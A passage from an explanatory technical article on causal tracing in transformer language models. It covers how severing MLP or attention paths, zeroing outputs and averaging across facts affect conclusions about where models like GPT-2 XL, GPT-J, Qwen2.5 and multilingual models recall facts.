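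4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 2. The difference is the part of the indirect effect that travelled through those MLP modules.
5. Repeat for every layer $l$, for several draws of noise and for many facts, and average.
6. Do the same with attention outputs in place of MLP outputs.

Freezing every MLP module at the token gives the same result as freezing only those above layer $l$, because the restored run is identical to the corrupted run up to layer $l$ and the lower modules already have their corrupted values. For the same reason, a severed run with no restored state must reproduce the corrupted run exactly, which provides a simple check on the code.

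Severing attention at the last subject token freezes the information that attention brings to that token from itself and the tokens before it. Later tokens can still attend to the last subject token. If they could not, no information from it would reach the end of the prompt, and every effect would disappear.

The running sum shows what each cut removes. Let $d^{(k)}$ be the difference between the token's state in the restored run and in the corrupted run after layer $k$, and let $\Delta a$ and $\Delta m$ be the changes in module outputs that the restoration causes. Then

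$$d^{(k)} = d^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\big(\Delta a^{(j)} + \Delta m^{(j)}\big).$$

Severing the MLP modules sets every $\Delta m$ to zero, and severing attention does the same to every $\Delta a$. With both severed, $d^{(k)} = d^{(l)}$, so the repair made at layer $l$ passes unchanged through the later layers at that token.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show how to read the test. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 90% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run.

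| Restored layer | Ordinary restored run | MLPs severed | Attention severed | Drop, MLPs | Drop, attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40% | 14% | 38% | 26 points | 2 points |
| 15 | 45% | 28% | 43% | 17 points | 2 points |
| 25 | 35% | 33% | 34% | 2 points | 1 point |

Restoring the hidden state at layer 5 has an indirect effect of 30 points, 26 of which depend on later MLP modules. The state at that layer may identify the landmark without yet containing its city. At layer 25, the effect is 25 points and only 2 depend on later MLPs, so the hidden state already contains the information that the remaining layers use to predict the city.

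The drop at a given layer reflects all the MLP modules above it, so the modules responsible for it are in the layers over which the drop shrinks, here somewhere between 6 and 25. A large drop at layer 5 is not evidence about the MLP in layer 5. This inference is approximate because the effects of separate layers may not be additive.

### Severed paths in Pearl's terms

Pearl defines a path-specific effect by deactivating connections instead of holding whole variables fixed. The researcher chooses a set of paths $g$ to keep active. Each function in the causal model then receives some inputs along $g$, which respond to the treatment, and other inputs that keep the values they would have had without it:

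$$f_i^{*}(pa_i) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^{*}(\bar g)\big).$$

The effect of the treatment in this altered model is the effect carried by $g$. In a severed run, the treatment replaces one corrupted state with its clean value, and the paths through later MLP modules at the same token are deactivated. The remaining indirect effect is a path-specific effect for all the other paths.

The drop has a precise meaning too. It is the loss from returning the MLP outputs to their corrupted values while the restored state stays in place. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), which uses mediation analysis to study discrimination, defines the indirect effect in just this form:

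$$E[Y(a)] - E[Y(a, M(a'))],$$

where $a$ stands for restoration, $a'$ for no restoration, and $M$ for the MLP outputs.

To measure Pearl's indirect effect, one would leave the state corrupted and insert only the MLP outputs from the ordinary restored run. This gives the same result as severing in a linear system, but the two can differ widely in a transformer. In the invented example, inserting those outputs alone might raise the probability of "Seattle" by 8 points, from 10% to 18%, although severing them lowers the restored run's probability by 26 points. The difference would mean that the outputs help mostly in combination with the restored state.

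Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the idea into a general method. They copy the shared parts of a network until every path has its own input, then feed one prompt to the paths they consider important and another to the rest. A network of two layers with skip connections has four such paths. In GPT-2 XL, a state restored at layer 15 can go through or around each of the 32 later MLP modules at its token. That makes $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, routes before counting attention, and severing the MLPs leaves only the one that bypasses all 32. The test can therefore show that MLP routes matter as a group, but not which of them matter.

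Finer selections are possible but laborious. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested which paths let a small attention-only model continue repeated text. Their first guess explained 28.2% of the behaviour, and adding more paths raised this to 48.6%.

Which paths count as direct also depends on which modules a researcher freezes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) freezes the attention heads between two components in GPT-2 small but lets the MLP modules recompute, so a signal that passes through an MLP still counts as direct. Severing the MLPs in causal tracing instead freezes the MLP modules and lets attention recompute.

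### The result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the test on the same 1,000 facts as their main experiment. With the MLP modules severed, states in the lowest layers at the last subject token lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention produced no such transition between lower and higher layers. The paper shows the comparison in a bar chart and describes its shape, but doesn't give the size of the gap in the text.

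"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact. Restoring a low-layer state can recover the answer only if later MLP modules process it, while restoring a higher-layer state can do so without them. The MLPs in between must therefore convert the state into a form that the rest of the model can use. This fits the localized factual association hypothesis.

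The two curves have to meet by the last layer, because the higher the restored layer, the fewer MLP modules remain above it, and the last layer has none. Their meeting well before that is informative, because at those earlier layers restoring a state still has an effect that severing the MLPs could reduce.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) replicated a narrower version of the test in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts and severing only the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, severing MLPs reduced the average indirect effect by 69.5%, while severing attention reduced it by 31.3%. The MLPs again mattered more, but the second result suggests that attention also plays a role.

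### GPT-J and the choice of layers to edit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, a method for inserting thousands of facts into a model by changing MLP weights in several layers. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, with ten draws of noise for each.

Meng et al. had a particular reason to sever attention in GPT-J: restoring attention outputs in its earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, unlike in GPT-2 XL. But severing attention did not shift the curve of causal effects, whereas severing the MLP modules opened a large gap from the original curve that shrank after layer 8. They interpreted the early attention effect as the model recognizing the pieces of a name as one unit, and the MLP gap as recall.

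They then chose layers 3 to 8 for editing because the gap was largest there. The earlier study had used the test to pick a single layer. However, a gap at layer 8 reflects the contribution of MLP modules from layer 9 upwards. If the gap stayed equally large from layer 3 to layer 8 and only then began to shrink, the measurement alone would point to the layers just after the chosen range. There may still be good reason to write a fact slightly early, since it has to be in the running sum before attention carries it to later tokens, but the trace does not establish this.

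Later work has not applied the rule consistently. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) describes MEMIT as editing a five-layer window that ends at the highest effect in the severed trace. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) compared the two severed curves in Google's Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 because the curves were furthest apart there. Such rules can select different layers. In the invented example, the gap between the ordinary and MLP-severed runs is largest at layer 5, but the effect with MLPs severed is highest at layer 25. These rules do not necessarily find good layers to edit, and Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing in general does not.

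The layers where the gap appears also vary with the task. Gupta and colleagues severed modules in GPT-2 XL while it judged whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. Without training on the task, the model scored 51.3%, close to chance, and its traces had no clear structure. After fine-tuning, it scored 77.1%, and severing the MLPs produced a clear gap in earlier layers than for encyclopedic facts. This comparison is only suggestive, because fine-tuning may itself have changed which layers the model relies on.

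### Clean and corrupted signals in one run

A severed run combines a clean sum up to layer $l$ with MLP outputs that the model computed for a noised name, a combination that ordinary text never produces. The corrupted outputs may also interfere with the prediction, for example by adding features of some other landmark. The drop could then come partly from this interference, and not only from the loss of a conversion step.

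Severing interferes more when the restored layer is earlier. In GPT-2 XL, it inserts 42 corrupted MLP outputs after layer 5, 22 after layer 25, and 7 after layer 40. The gap between the severed and unsevered results could therefore narrow with depth even if no group of layers had a special role.

Severing attention is a partial control for this, because it inserts just as many corrupted vectors and produced no transition. The control is weaker than it seems, because the attention outputs may stay close to their corrupted values even without severing, in which case severing them has little effect. Suppose the experimenter restores the state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle". The earlier states at "Space" and "Need" stay noisy, and attention at "le" mostly gathers information from them. The restoration can change how much "le" attends to each of them and what it reads from itself, but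 it cannot remove their noise.

The test favours MLPs at the last subject token because an MLP module there works only on the restored state, while attention also reads from earlier subject tokens that are still noised. The absence of a gap when attention is severed is fair evidence that a restored state does not need further attention at its own token. It is poor evidence that attention was unimportant in the clean run, where it had to combine the tokens of the name.

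Severing attention can matter when the subject is left intact. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) noised the words that express the relation in GPT-2 XL instead of the subject. At the last noised token, severing the MLPs mattered in the early and middle layers, but severing attention in layers 10 to 20 also made a significant difference. In a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation words come after the subject, so a restored state there can direct attention to the intact name. Wei and colleagues conclude that these attention parameters help store knowledge of relations, but the result fits equally well with attention fetching information about the subject.

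Freezing fewer modules would help separate conversion from interference. An experimenter could sever ten MLP modules at a time and move the block up through the layers, so that the number of corrupted outputs is the same for each restored state. Freezing the modules at their average outputs over many prompts would also help.

### One token and one kind of module at a time

The test severs modules only at the last subject token. In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is", "in" and "downtown" have 48 MLP modules each, and all 144 remain active. If "downtown" attends to the restored state and its own MLPs then compute the city, the test counts this as an effect that avoids MLPs. The higher-layer effects survive severing, so no further MLP computation is needed at the subject, but the test doesn't show how much occurs at later tokens.

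Modules can also compensate for one another. When the MLPs are frozen, attention at the same token still recomputes from the altered state and might supply part of the MLPs' missing contribution. Suppose restoring a state recovers 30 points, and either kind of module can produce most of that recovery without the other. Severing only the MLPs or only attention might leave 28 points, while severing both might leave 5. The small drop from each single cut would then hide how much the recovery depends on the two together. Meng et al. severed one kind of module at a time in their GPT-2 XL and GPT-J tests, so their results cannot rule this out.

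Choe and colleagues give a similar explanation for conflicting results in Qwen models, where restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect but severing them had little. They suggest that information can reach its destination by another route when one attention layer is blocked, whereas an MLP works on each token separately and is harder to bypass. They did not test this directly, and the noisy earlier tokens are another possible explanation.

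### How severing differs from setting an output to zero

A simpler intervention sets a module's output to zero. To see the difference, write the MLP output in the ordinary restored run as

$$m = m_{*} + \Delta m,$$

where $m_{*}$ is the output in the corrupted run and $\Delta m$ is the change caused by the restored state. Severing removes only $\Delta m$. Zeroing removes both terms, including anything the module writes regardless of the subject.

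A module that adds the same large vector for every name would therefore look vital under zeroing and irrelevant under severing. GPT-2's first MLP module, which affects the output on almost any task, is probably such a module. Zeroing it would damage factual recall, but that wouldn't show that the module recalls facts. Pearl draws the same distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Stopping the drug from causing headaches is different from abolishing headaches, because patients also get them for other reasons.

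Unlike severing, zeroing needs no noised run, so it avoids mixing in outputs computed for a garbled name. It can also reveal a module's part in assembling the name, which severing misses when the repaired state already contains the result. Choe and colleagues zeroed module outputs at the last subject token over five adjacent layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the count fell substantially when they blocked the early MLP layers, which agrees with the severing result.

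Zeroing a module's output blocks it completely, so some researchers consider it a more reliable test of attention than severing. But the remaining modules recompute after zeroing just as they do after severing, so they can still compensate. Zero may also be a value the module never produces in ordinary use, and removing a large vector changes how layer normalization rescales the rest of the sum.

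## Is the pattern the same for every fact?

No, the early site in GPT-2 XL appears in an average over 1,000 facts, and many individual facts differ from it. For some facts, an earlier word of the subject matters more than the last one, and for others the strongest effects are in different layers. When the model guesses or relies on a shortcut, the peak in the middle MLP modules largely disappears.

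### Exceptions in the original traces

Meng and colleagues published several traces that do not fit their average pattern. Two of their prompts have Microsoft as the answer. The trace for the file system NTFS is typical because the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter of the acronym. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. Some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media".

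The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". Its prediction of where Madame de Montesson, a French noblewoman, died depends mainly on "Madame". In one of these traces, restoring a hidden state at the last subject token made the correct answer less likely.

The state at "Windows" is the same whether the next words are "Media Player" or "Vista", so it cannot contain anything specific to the media player. The model probably answers from what it associates with Windows in general, which is enough to identify the right company. "Madame" doesn't identify a particular person, but it makes a French setting likely, which makes Paris a good guess for where a noblewoman died.

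In another exception, GPT-2 XL predicts with low confidence that a musician plays the piano. No window of MLP outputs within the name is decisive, and the model seems to rely on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. Meng and colleagues call their exceptions representative but do not count how often they occur.

### Where 652 facts peak in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues found the layer where the MLP effect peaked for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. A substantial share of the peaks were outside layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), the range that MEMIT edits in this model. Many were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

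Some of this spread probably comes from the method. Clipped windows can affect the peaks in the first few layers, but not those in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues also took the largest effect at any token for each layer, so a peak at layer 18 could come from the last token of the prompt rather than from the subject. Their distribution of peak layers therefore also reflects differences between tokens.

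The layer with the largest effect can also be a poor summary of a fact's trace. For 578 of the 652 facts, four or more other layers had at least half the largest effect. Small random differences could easily change which of these layers ranks first.

The selection of facts adds to the problem. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known if the correct object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated. For 163 of the 652 facts, the model gave that object a probability below 2% as the next token, so noise could lower the probability by less than two percentage points. Facts probably differ in where their tracing effects peak, but this distribution likely exaggerates the differences.

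### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can give the right answer without recalling the fact. For example, it might infer from a Korean-sounding name that a person is a South Korean citizen. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts by how the model probably arrived at its answer and traced each group separately.

They treated an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same question. They then looked for three kinds of shortcut: the answer overlaps with the subject's name, the name suggests a place, or the wording suggests the answer whatever the subject is. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had probably memorized facts about the subject.

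| Group | Subjects and answers | Example from GPT-2 XL | Result of tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Popular subject, confident and correct answer, no shortcut found | Thomas Ong is a citizen of: Singapore | Clear peak in middle MLP modules at the last subject token |
| Shortcut | Invented subject, confident answer, one shortcut found | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of: Japan | No decisive token |
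| Guess | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in: Russia | Strong effects in late layers at the last prompt token |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence that does not ask for a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in: the | Strong effects in late layers at the last prompt token |

They traced 1,000 prompts from each group and reported normalized effects. Only the recall group clearly reproduced the early site, and its late site was much weaker than those of the guess and generic text groups. Among the shortcut groups, the last prompt token mattered more when the prompt's wording suggested the answer than when the subject's name did, as one would expect if the model was largely ignoring the subject when it relied on the wording.

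Saynova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where they blocked the last prompt token from attending to the subject in several layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to about 80% for recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. When the wording alone suggested the answer, blocking attention to the subject made that answer more likely.

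They also trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's group from its tracing effects at three tokens. For GPT-2 XL, it classified 73% of 1,000 new prompts correctly, compared with 25% by chance. It correctly identified 91% of the generic texts but only 55% of the guesses, so a single trace doesn't reliably show whether the model was guessing.

The groups also differ in other ways. Every subject in the shortcut group is invented, which rules out memorization, but a shortcut about a real person might produce a different trace. The recall group contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 separate facts, many of them in several wordings, so it provides less independent evidence than 1,322 separate facts would.

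The pattern also varies with the model's confidence. The main traces used the prompts whose answers had the highest probabilities, but in a low-probability sample, the last prompt token had larger effects. Saynova and colleagues suggest that their test of confidence may be imperfect, or that the model works differently when its predictions are weak.

### Grammar and memorized phrases

If the middle MLP modules retrieve facts, they should matter less when predicting a word requires only grammar. Niu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. In a sentence such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys", they treated "those" as the subject to corrupt and "guys" as the answer to recover.

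For subject-verb agreement, attention had its strongest effects near layer 25 and MLP modules had theirs in layers 30 to 35. This is closer to the reverse of the usual pattern, in which MLP modules have their effects at an early site and attention at a late one.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the division of labour is less stable than Meng and colleagues believed. They point out that some factual traces lack it too. In one of the original examples, MLP modules have strong effects at both sites. The average over many facts also shows an MLP effect at the late site, though a weaker one.

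Saynova and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar result. They argue that the missing early site in generic text supports the original hypothesis, because the model has no fact to retrieve there. The two views are partly compatible, because the grammar results are evidence against each part of the model having the same role in every kind of prediction, but they do not show that the middle MLP modules are unimportant for facts. The comparison is also imperfect, because "those" is a single common word close to the end of the prompt, so the model does not have to combine the tokens of a long name.

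The small forum replication on GPT-2 XL compared facts with text that the model had memorized word for word. Its author looked for the layers where restoring the corrupted token stopped helping and restoring the last prompt token began to help. This change marks roughly where attention carries the information to the end of the prompt.

| Kind of text | Example | Layers where the change occurred |
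| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized string | ".co." followed by "uk" | About 7 to 13 |
| Memorized English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | About 15 to 22 |
| Fact | The capital city of Wales | About 25 to 35 |

The model seems to need fewer layers to continue a familiar string than to recall a fact. But the memorized prompts may just have been easier, since the model was usually more confident about them. They also tended to have fewer words between the corrupted token and the answer, although changing that distance in a few prompts made little difference.

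In an informal test, the same author found that facts the model had made up produced traces much like those of real facts. This conflicts with the results for invented subjects in the shortcut group. The test was too brief to resolve this conflict, but it is a reason not to treat a familiar-looking trace as proof that the model has recalled a true fact.

### How correct answers mix these kinds

Meng and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, which does not separate recall from shortcuts or lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 such prompts from CounterFact:

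| Result of the inspection | Prompts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible shortcut | 510 | 42% |
| Popular subject and no shortcut found | 478 | 40% |
| No shortcut found, but subject obscure or popularity unknown | 221 | 18% |

The last row is calculated from their figures. They could not identify guesses because the dataset gives only one wording of each prompt, so some of the 478 may be guesses too.

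The figure of 510 could be too high or too low. To test for a shortcut in the wording, Saynova and colleagues replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the model's answer was still among its ten most likely tokens. The answer can stay among those ten even if the model also remembers the fact. To test for a shortcut in a name, they asked the model in which city or country the full name was common. A model that remembers that the author Astrid Lindgren was Swedish might answer "Sweden" to that question too. But they also found signs of shortcuts that their tests missed, especially for subjects that are not people.

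In some prompts, the words that the model had added before the object made the answer easy to guess. One prompt ends with "plays the sport of ice", which suggests "hockey", and another ends with "in the field of quantum". Eight prompts contained the word "not", so the supposedly correct object made the sentence false. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely on average, and Saynova and colleagues had found a possible shortcut in the wording of 18 of them.

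An average over such a mixture can look like the trace of a single mechanism. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the prompts and has a mean indirect effect $\mathrm{AIE}_k$ at some site, then

$$\mathrm{AIE} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AIE}_k.$$

Suppose recall, shortcuts and guesses each make up a third of the prompts, with these invented effects at the early site:

| Group | Total effect | Normalized effect | Indirect effect |
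| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 60 points | 50% | 30 points |
| Shortcut | 10 points | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Guess | 5 points | 5% | 0.25 points |

The average indirect effect is 10.25 points, and about 98% of it comes from the recall group. Dividing by the average total effect of 25 points gives 41%, which is close to the value for recall and far from the other two. Averaging the normalized effects instead, which weights each prompt equally, gives 20%, but this does not match any of the three groups either.

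Saynova and colleagues found the same problem in real traces. They combined 330 prompts answered by recall with 340 answered by shortcuts and 330 answered by guessing. The average again showed a decisive role for middle-layer MLP modules at the last subject token, even though two-thirds of the prompts came from groups that did not show this pattern on their own. Normalizing the effects weakened the peak but did not remove it. They present this as evidence that an average could hide such a mixture, not as proof that the 2022 results came from one.

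Narrow confidence intervals do not rule out a mixture either, because they measure only how precisely the mean was estimated, and most facts can still be far from it. To show that the early site is typical, a study would also have to report how many individual facts have their strongest subject effect there, preferably counting recall, shortcuts and guesses separately.

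## Do other transformer language models show the same site?

Most other models show the same site. Researchers have traced more than twenty dense models that read left to right (a dense model sends every token through all of a layer's weights), and nearly all have strong effects at the last subject token in the early or middle layers. The depth varies, and so does the module with the largest effect. In several models, especially Alibaba's Qwen family, attention in the first few layers also has a large effect, and two studies disagree about whether it is larger than that of the MLP modules. One multilingual model has no early MLP site.

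### The first replications, in 2022

Meng and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), and two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). For the EleutherAI models, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped any for which the EleutherAI model predicted a different word. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, therefore also got every fact in those traces right, so well-known facts are probably overrepresented.

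All four models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLP modules had large effects, though the peak layer varied by model. Restoring a hidden state at an earlier subject token did little in the smaller models, but in GPT-NeoX it made the correct answer less likely. This may be because a clean "Space" followed by a noisy "Needle", for example, points the model towards some other name.

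GPT-J and GPT-NeoX differed from GPT-2 mainly in that attention in their first layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention parameters may play a larger part in storing facts in these models. They also suggested that a shallower model may have to process the subject's name within a layer or two because it has fewer layers in total.

Depth is a weak explanation because GPT-NeoX has 44 layers, only four fewer than GPT-2 XL. It is weaker still given later traces by Choe and colleagues, in which early attention matters in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers like GPT-2 XL, but has no clear effect in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) or GPT-2 Medium (24). Position encoding is another candidate, since GPT-J and GPT-NeoX use rotary encodings, and Busigin and Pinter found that rotary models join word pieces in fewer layers. But LLaMA models also use rotary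 encodings, and their restoration traces show mainly MLP effects.

### Seventeen models and 100 facts

In 2025, Choe and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 17 models: five from the GPT family (GPT-2 in four sizes, and GPT-J), three LLaMA models from Meta, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training existing Qwen and LLaMA models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, so eight of the 17 have a Qwen architecture and four have a LLaMA architecture.

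Choe and colleagues traced 100 CounterFact facts whose objects the model predicted correctly, set the noise at three standard deviations of the subject embeddings, and reported raw indirect effects. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP modules had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, early attention had notably high effects. They conclude that Qwen-based models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

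Results for the other sizes are less clear. In the rest of the Qwen family, restoring either MLP or attention outputs in the early layers had a strong effect. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong effect from early attention, unlike GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, which share its basic design, so model family cannot be the whole explanation. The distilled models generally resembled the models they came from, which suggests that the pattern arises during pretraining.

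Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that might explain the difference, but found none that explained it alone. LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than Qwen2.5-14B (14,336 hidden units against 13,824), yet LLaMA shows the MLP pattern and Qwen shows the attention pattern. Both families use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values, and their vocabularies are similar in size (about 128,000 tokens for LLaMA and 152,000 for Qwen). Differences in training remain a possible cause, but Choe and colleagues did not vary the training.

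### Restoring, severing and zeroing disagree about Qwen

A strong effect from restoring early attention should shrink when the experimenter severs attention, if the restored states act through it. In Qwen it hardly did. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated and measured the drop in the average indirect effect:

| Model | Drop with attention severed | Drop with MLPs severed |
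| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B depends on its MLPs more than GPT-2 XL does, and less on attention.

Zeroing module outputs gave a different result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, zeroing early attention sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, as in GPT-2 XL, zeroing the early MLPs had this effect. Choe and colleagues trust zeroing more because they think information can bypass a severed attention layer.

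That argument is plausible when only one layer is severed. But they also severed attention across layers 0 to 15 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the effect again fell only slightly. If they froze all those layers at once, as the original procedure does, the information could not have bypassed the severed layers through another early attention layer at that token. It would have had to travel through the MLPs, attention in later layers, or later tokens that attend to the subject.

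A simpler account fits all three results: early attention identifies the subject, and the MLPs then retrieve facts about it.

- Restoring early attention outputs helps because, in the clean run, those outputs carried information about the intact name.
- Severing attention does little because a hidden state restored at layer 5 already contains everything attention added in layers 0 to 5. Attention in the layers above reads mostly from subject tokens that are still noisy.
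- Severing the MLPs removes most of the effect because the retrieval has yet to happen.
- Zeroing attention on an intact prompt does damage because the last subject token never receives the rest of the name.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues had interpreted the early attention effect in GPT-J in much the same way.

One experiment by Choe and colleagues seems to count against this account, but its result has another possible explanation. They used 100 facts with one-token subjects, where attention has no name to assemble, and early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. But a token also attends to itself, so the clean attention output for a one-token subject can supply the word's identity despite the noise in its embedding. Restoring that output would therefore help even if attention stored no facts.

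One-token subjects would also allow a cleaner severing test, because they leave no other noisy subject tokens for attention to draw on. Choe and colleagues report only restoration results for these subjects. Another useful test would restore the early attention outputs while severing the MLPs above. If attention only identifies the subject, most of the recovery should disappear.

Zeroing also gives inconsistent results. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention outputs had no clear effect at the last subject token, but zeroing early attention clearly reduced subject-related words. Choe and colleagues call their results for the distilled Qwen-7B model inconsistent. The measure also counts any words associated with the subject, and a model can lose many of those while still answering the question in the prompt.

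### Is the attention effect really in the fourth layer?

To measure how unevenly a module's effects were spread over the layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. With $x_i$ for the normalized effect at layer $i$ and $L$ for the number of layers,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if every layer has the same effect and $(L-1)/L$ if one layer has the entire effect, which is 0.96 for 28 layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled version, the attention effects were highly concentrated and peaked at the fourth layer. The coefficient doesn't measure importance, because multiplying every effect by ten leaves it unchanged. A module with a tiny effect in only one layer therefore scores as high as a module with a large effect in only one layer.

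The position of the peak may come from the restoration window. Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module at a specific layer and give no window size, but they adapted code from Meng and colleagues, whose experiments restored ten layers at a time. With that window size, layer 4 is the first layer whose window isn't cut off at the start of the network, and many of the MLP peaks that Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J were at layer 4 for that reason. The decisive attention layer in Qwen could therefore be layer 0 or 1.

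### A larger Qwen model with the MLPs in front

Park and Jo traced the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as a baseline for their work on masked-diffusion models. In both models, they found the early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP modules. Qwen also had an early attention effect, which they describe as secondary.

The early site was strong in both LLaMA and Qwen. When Park and Jo split the facts into thirds by clean probability, the peak normalized effect ranged from 65% to 86% in LLaMA and from 69% to 77% in Qwen. The peak stayed in the early to middle layers in every group. When they traced LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 Medium, the early MLP effects were also strongest at the last subject token.

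Several differences could explain why the two studies rank Qwen's modules differently.

Model size is a more likely cause of the conflict than instruction tuning, given how little distillation changed the pattern. The evidence for attention is clearest in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues also found that both modules contributed, which is close to what Park and Jo report. Much of the conflict is therefore between a conclusion about the whole model family and a result for one of its larger members.

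Choe and colleagues used a sample of 100 facts. Park and Jo started from 1,209 and kept those each model predicted correctly. That left at least 835 for LLaMA and 676 for Qwen, counting only facts with a clean probability of 10% or more. If indirect effects vary between facts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the mean is 2 points with 100 facts and 0.8 with 676. A small gap between attention and MLPs could easily change sign in the smaller sample.

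Park and Jo restored a window of ten adjacent layers. A wide window favours modules whose contributions are spread over many layers, as those of MLPs usually are. If Choe and colleagues restored one layer at a time, a module whose effect is concentrated in one or two layers would have ranked higher. Both Qwen models have 28 layers, so a study could settle whether window size affects the ranking by tracing each model with windows of one, five and ten layers.

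Normalization divides both modules' effects on a fact by the same total effect, so it cannot change which module leads for that fact, but it can change which leads on average. Suppose noise removes 80 points from one fact, and restoring attention recovers 40 of them while restoring MLPs recovers 20. For a second fact, noise removes 10 points, and restoring attention recovers 1 while restoring MLPs recovers 8. Attention then leads on raw averages, by 20.5 points to 14, but the MLPs lead on normalized averages, by 52.5% to 30%. This would explain the conflict only if Qwen relied on attention mainly for facts with large total effects, which neither study reports.

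Both studies measured probabilities, which may have made early attention look stronger than it is. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports such a distortion in another model, EuroLLM. Attention at the last subject token seemed more important than the MLPs at the last prompt token when measured by probability, but not by logits. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for Qwen.

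On current evidence, early attention has an unusually large effect in Qwen2.5, but the claim that it replaces the MLPs as the place of recall is weak. Even in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, severing the MLPs removed most of the effect.

### Models trained on many languages

Fierro and colleagues traced two left-to-right models trained on many languages, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters and EuroLLM with 9 billion. After excluding languages with too few correct answers, they kept seven for XGLM and eight for EuroLLM, including English, Russian, Turkish and Arabic. The number of facts varied widely. For XGLM, there were 1,812 in English but only 213 in Ukrainian.

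They used noise at three standard deviations, drew it ten times for each fact, and measured effects in logits. Their windows covered about 12% of the layers (four layers in XGLM and five in EuroLLM), compared with 21% in the original GPT-2 XL experiment.

EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, in much the same position in every language. XGLM had no such site, even in English. The narrower window is unlikely to be the reason, because a window covering a similar share of the layers did reveal the site in EuroLLM. XGLM is a clear exception to the summary by Fierro and colleagues, which describes the early site as consistent across models. Tracing XGLM with subject swapping would show whether it has an early site that noise fails to reveal.

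The late site also differed. In GPT-2 XL, attention dominates at the end of the prompt, but in both multilingual models, the MLPs there had strong effects too. As another check, Fierro and colleagues converted each module's output at the last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and recorded when the answer ranked top. In most languages, an MLP often ranked the answer top before any attention layer did. In English, attention usually did so earlier, as in GPT-2 XL. The late MLPs may therefore contribute more to the answer in other languages, perhaps because the model has to give it in the right language.

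Much larger multilingual models give a similar but less detailed result for the early site. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) traced capital-city facts in Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B, using prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their translations into German, Dutch and French. Restoring hidden states had strong effects at the subject in the middle layers and again later in the model, at similar depths in each language.

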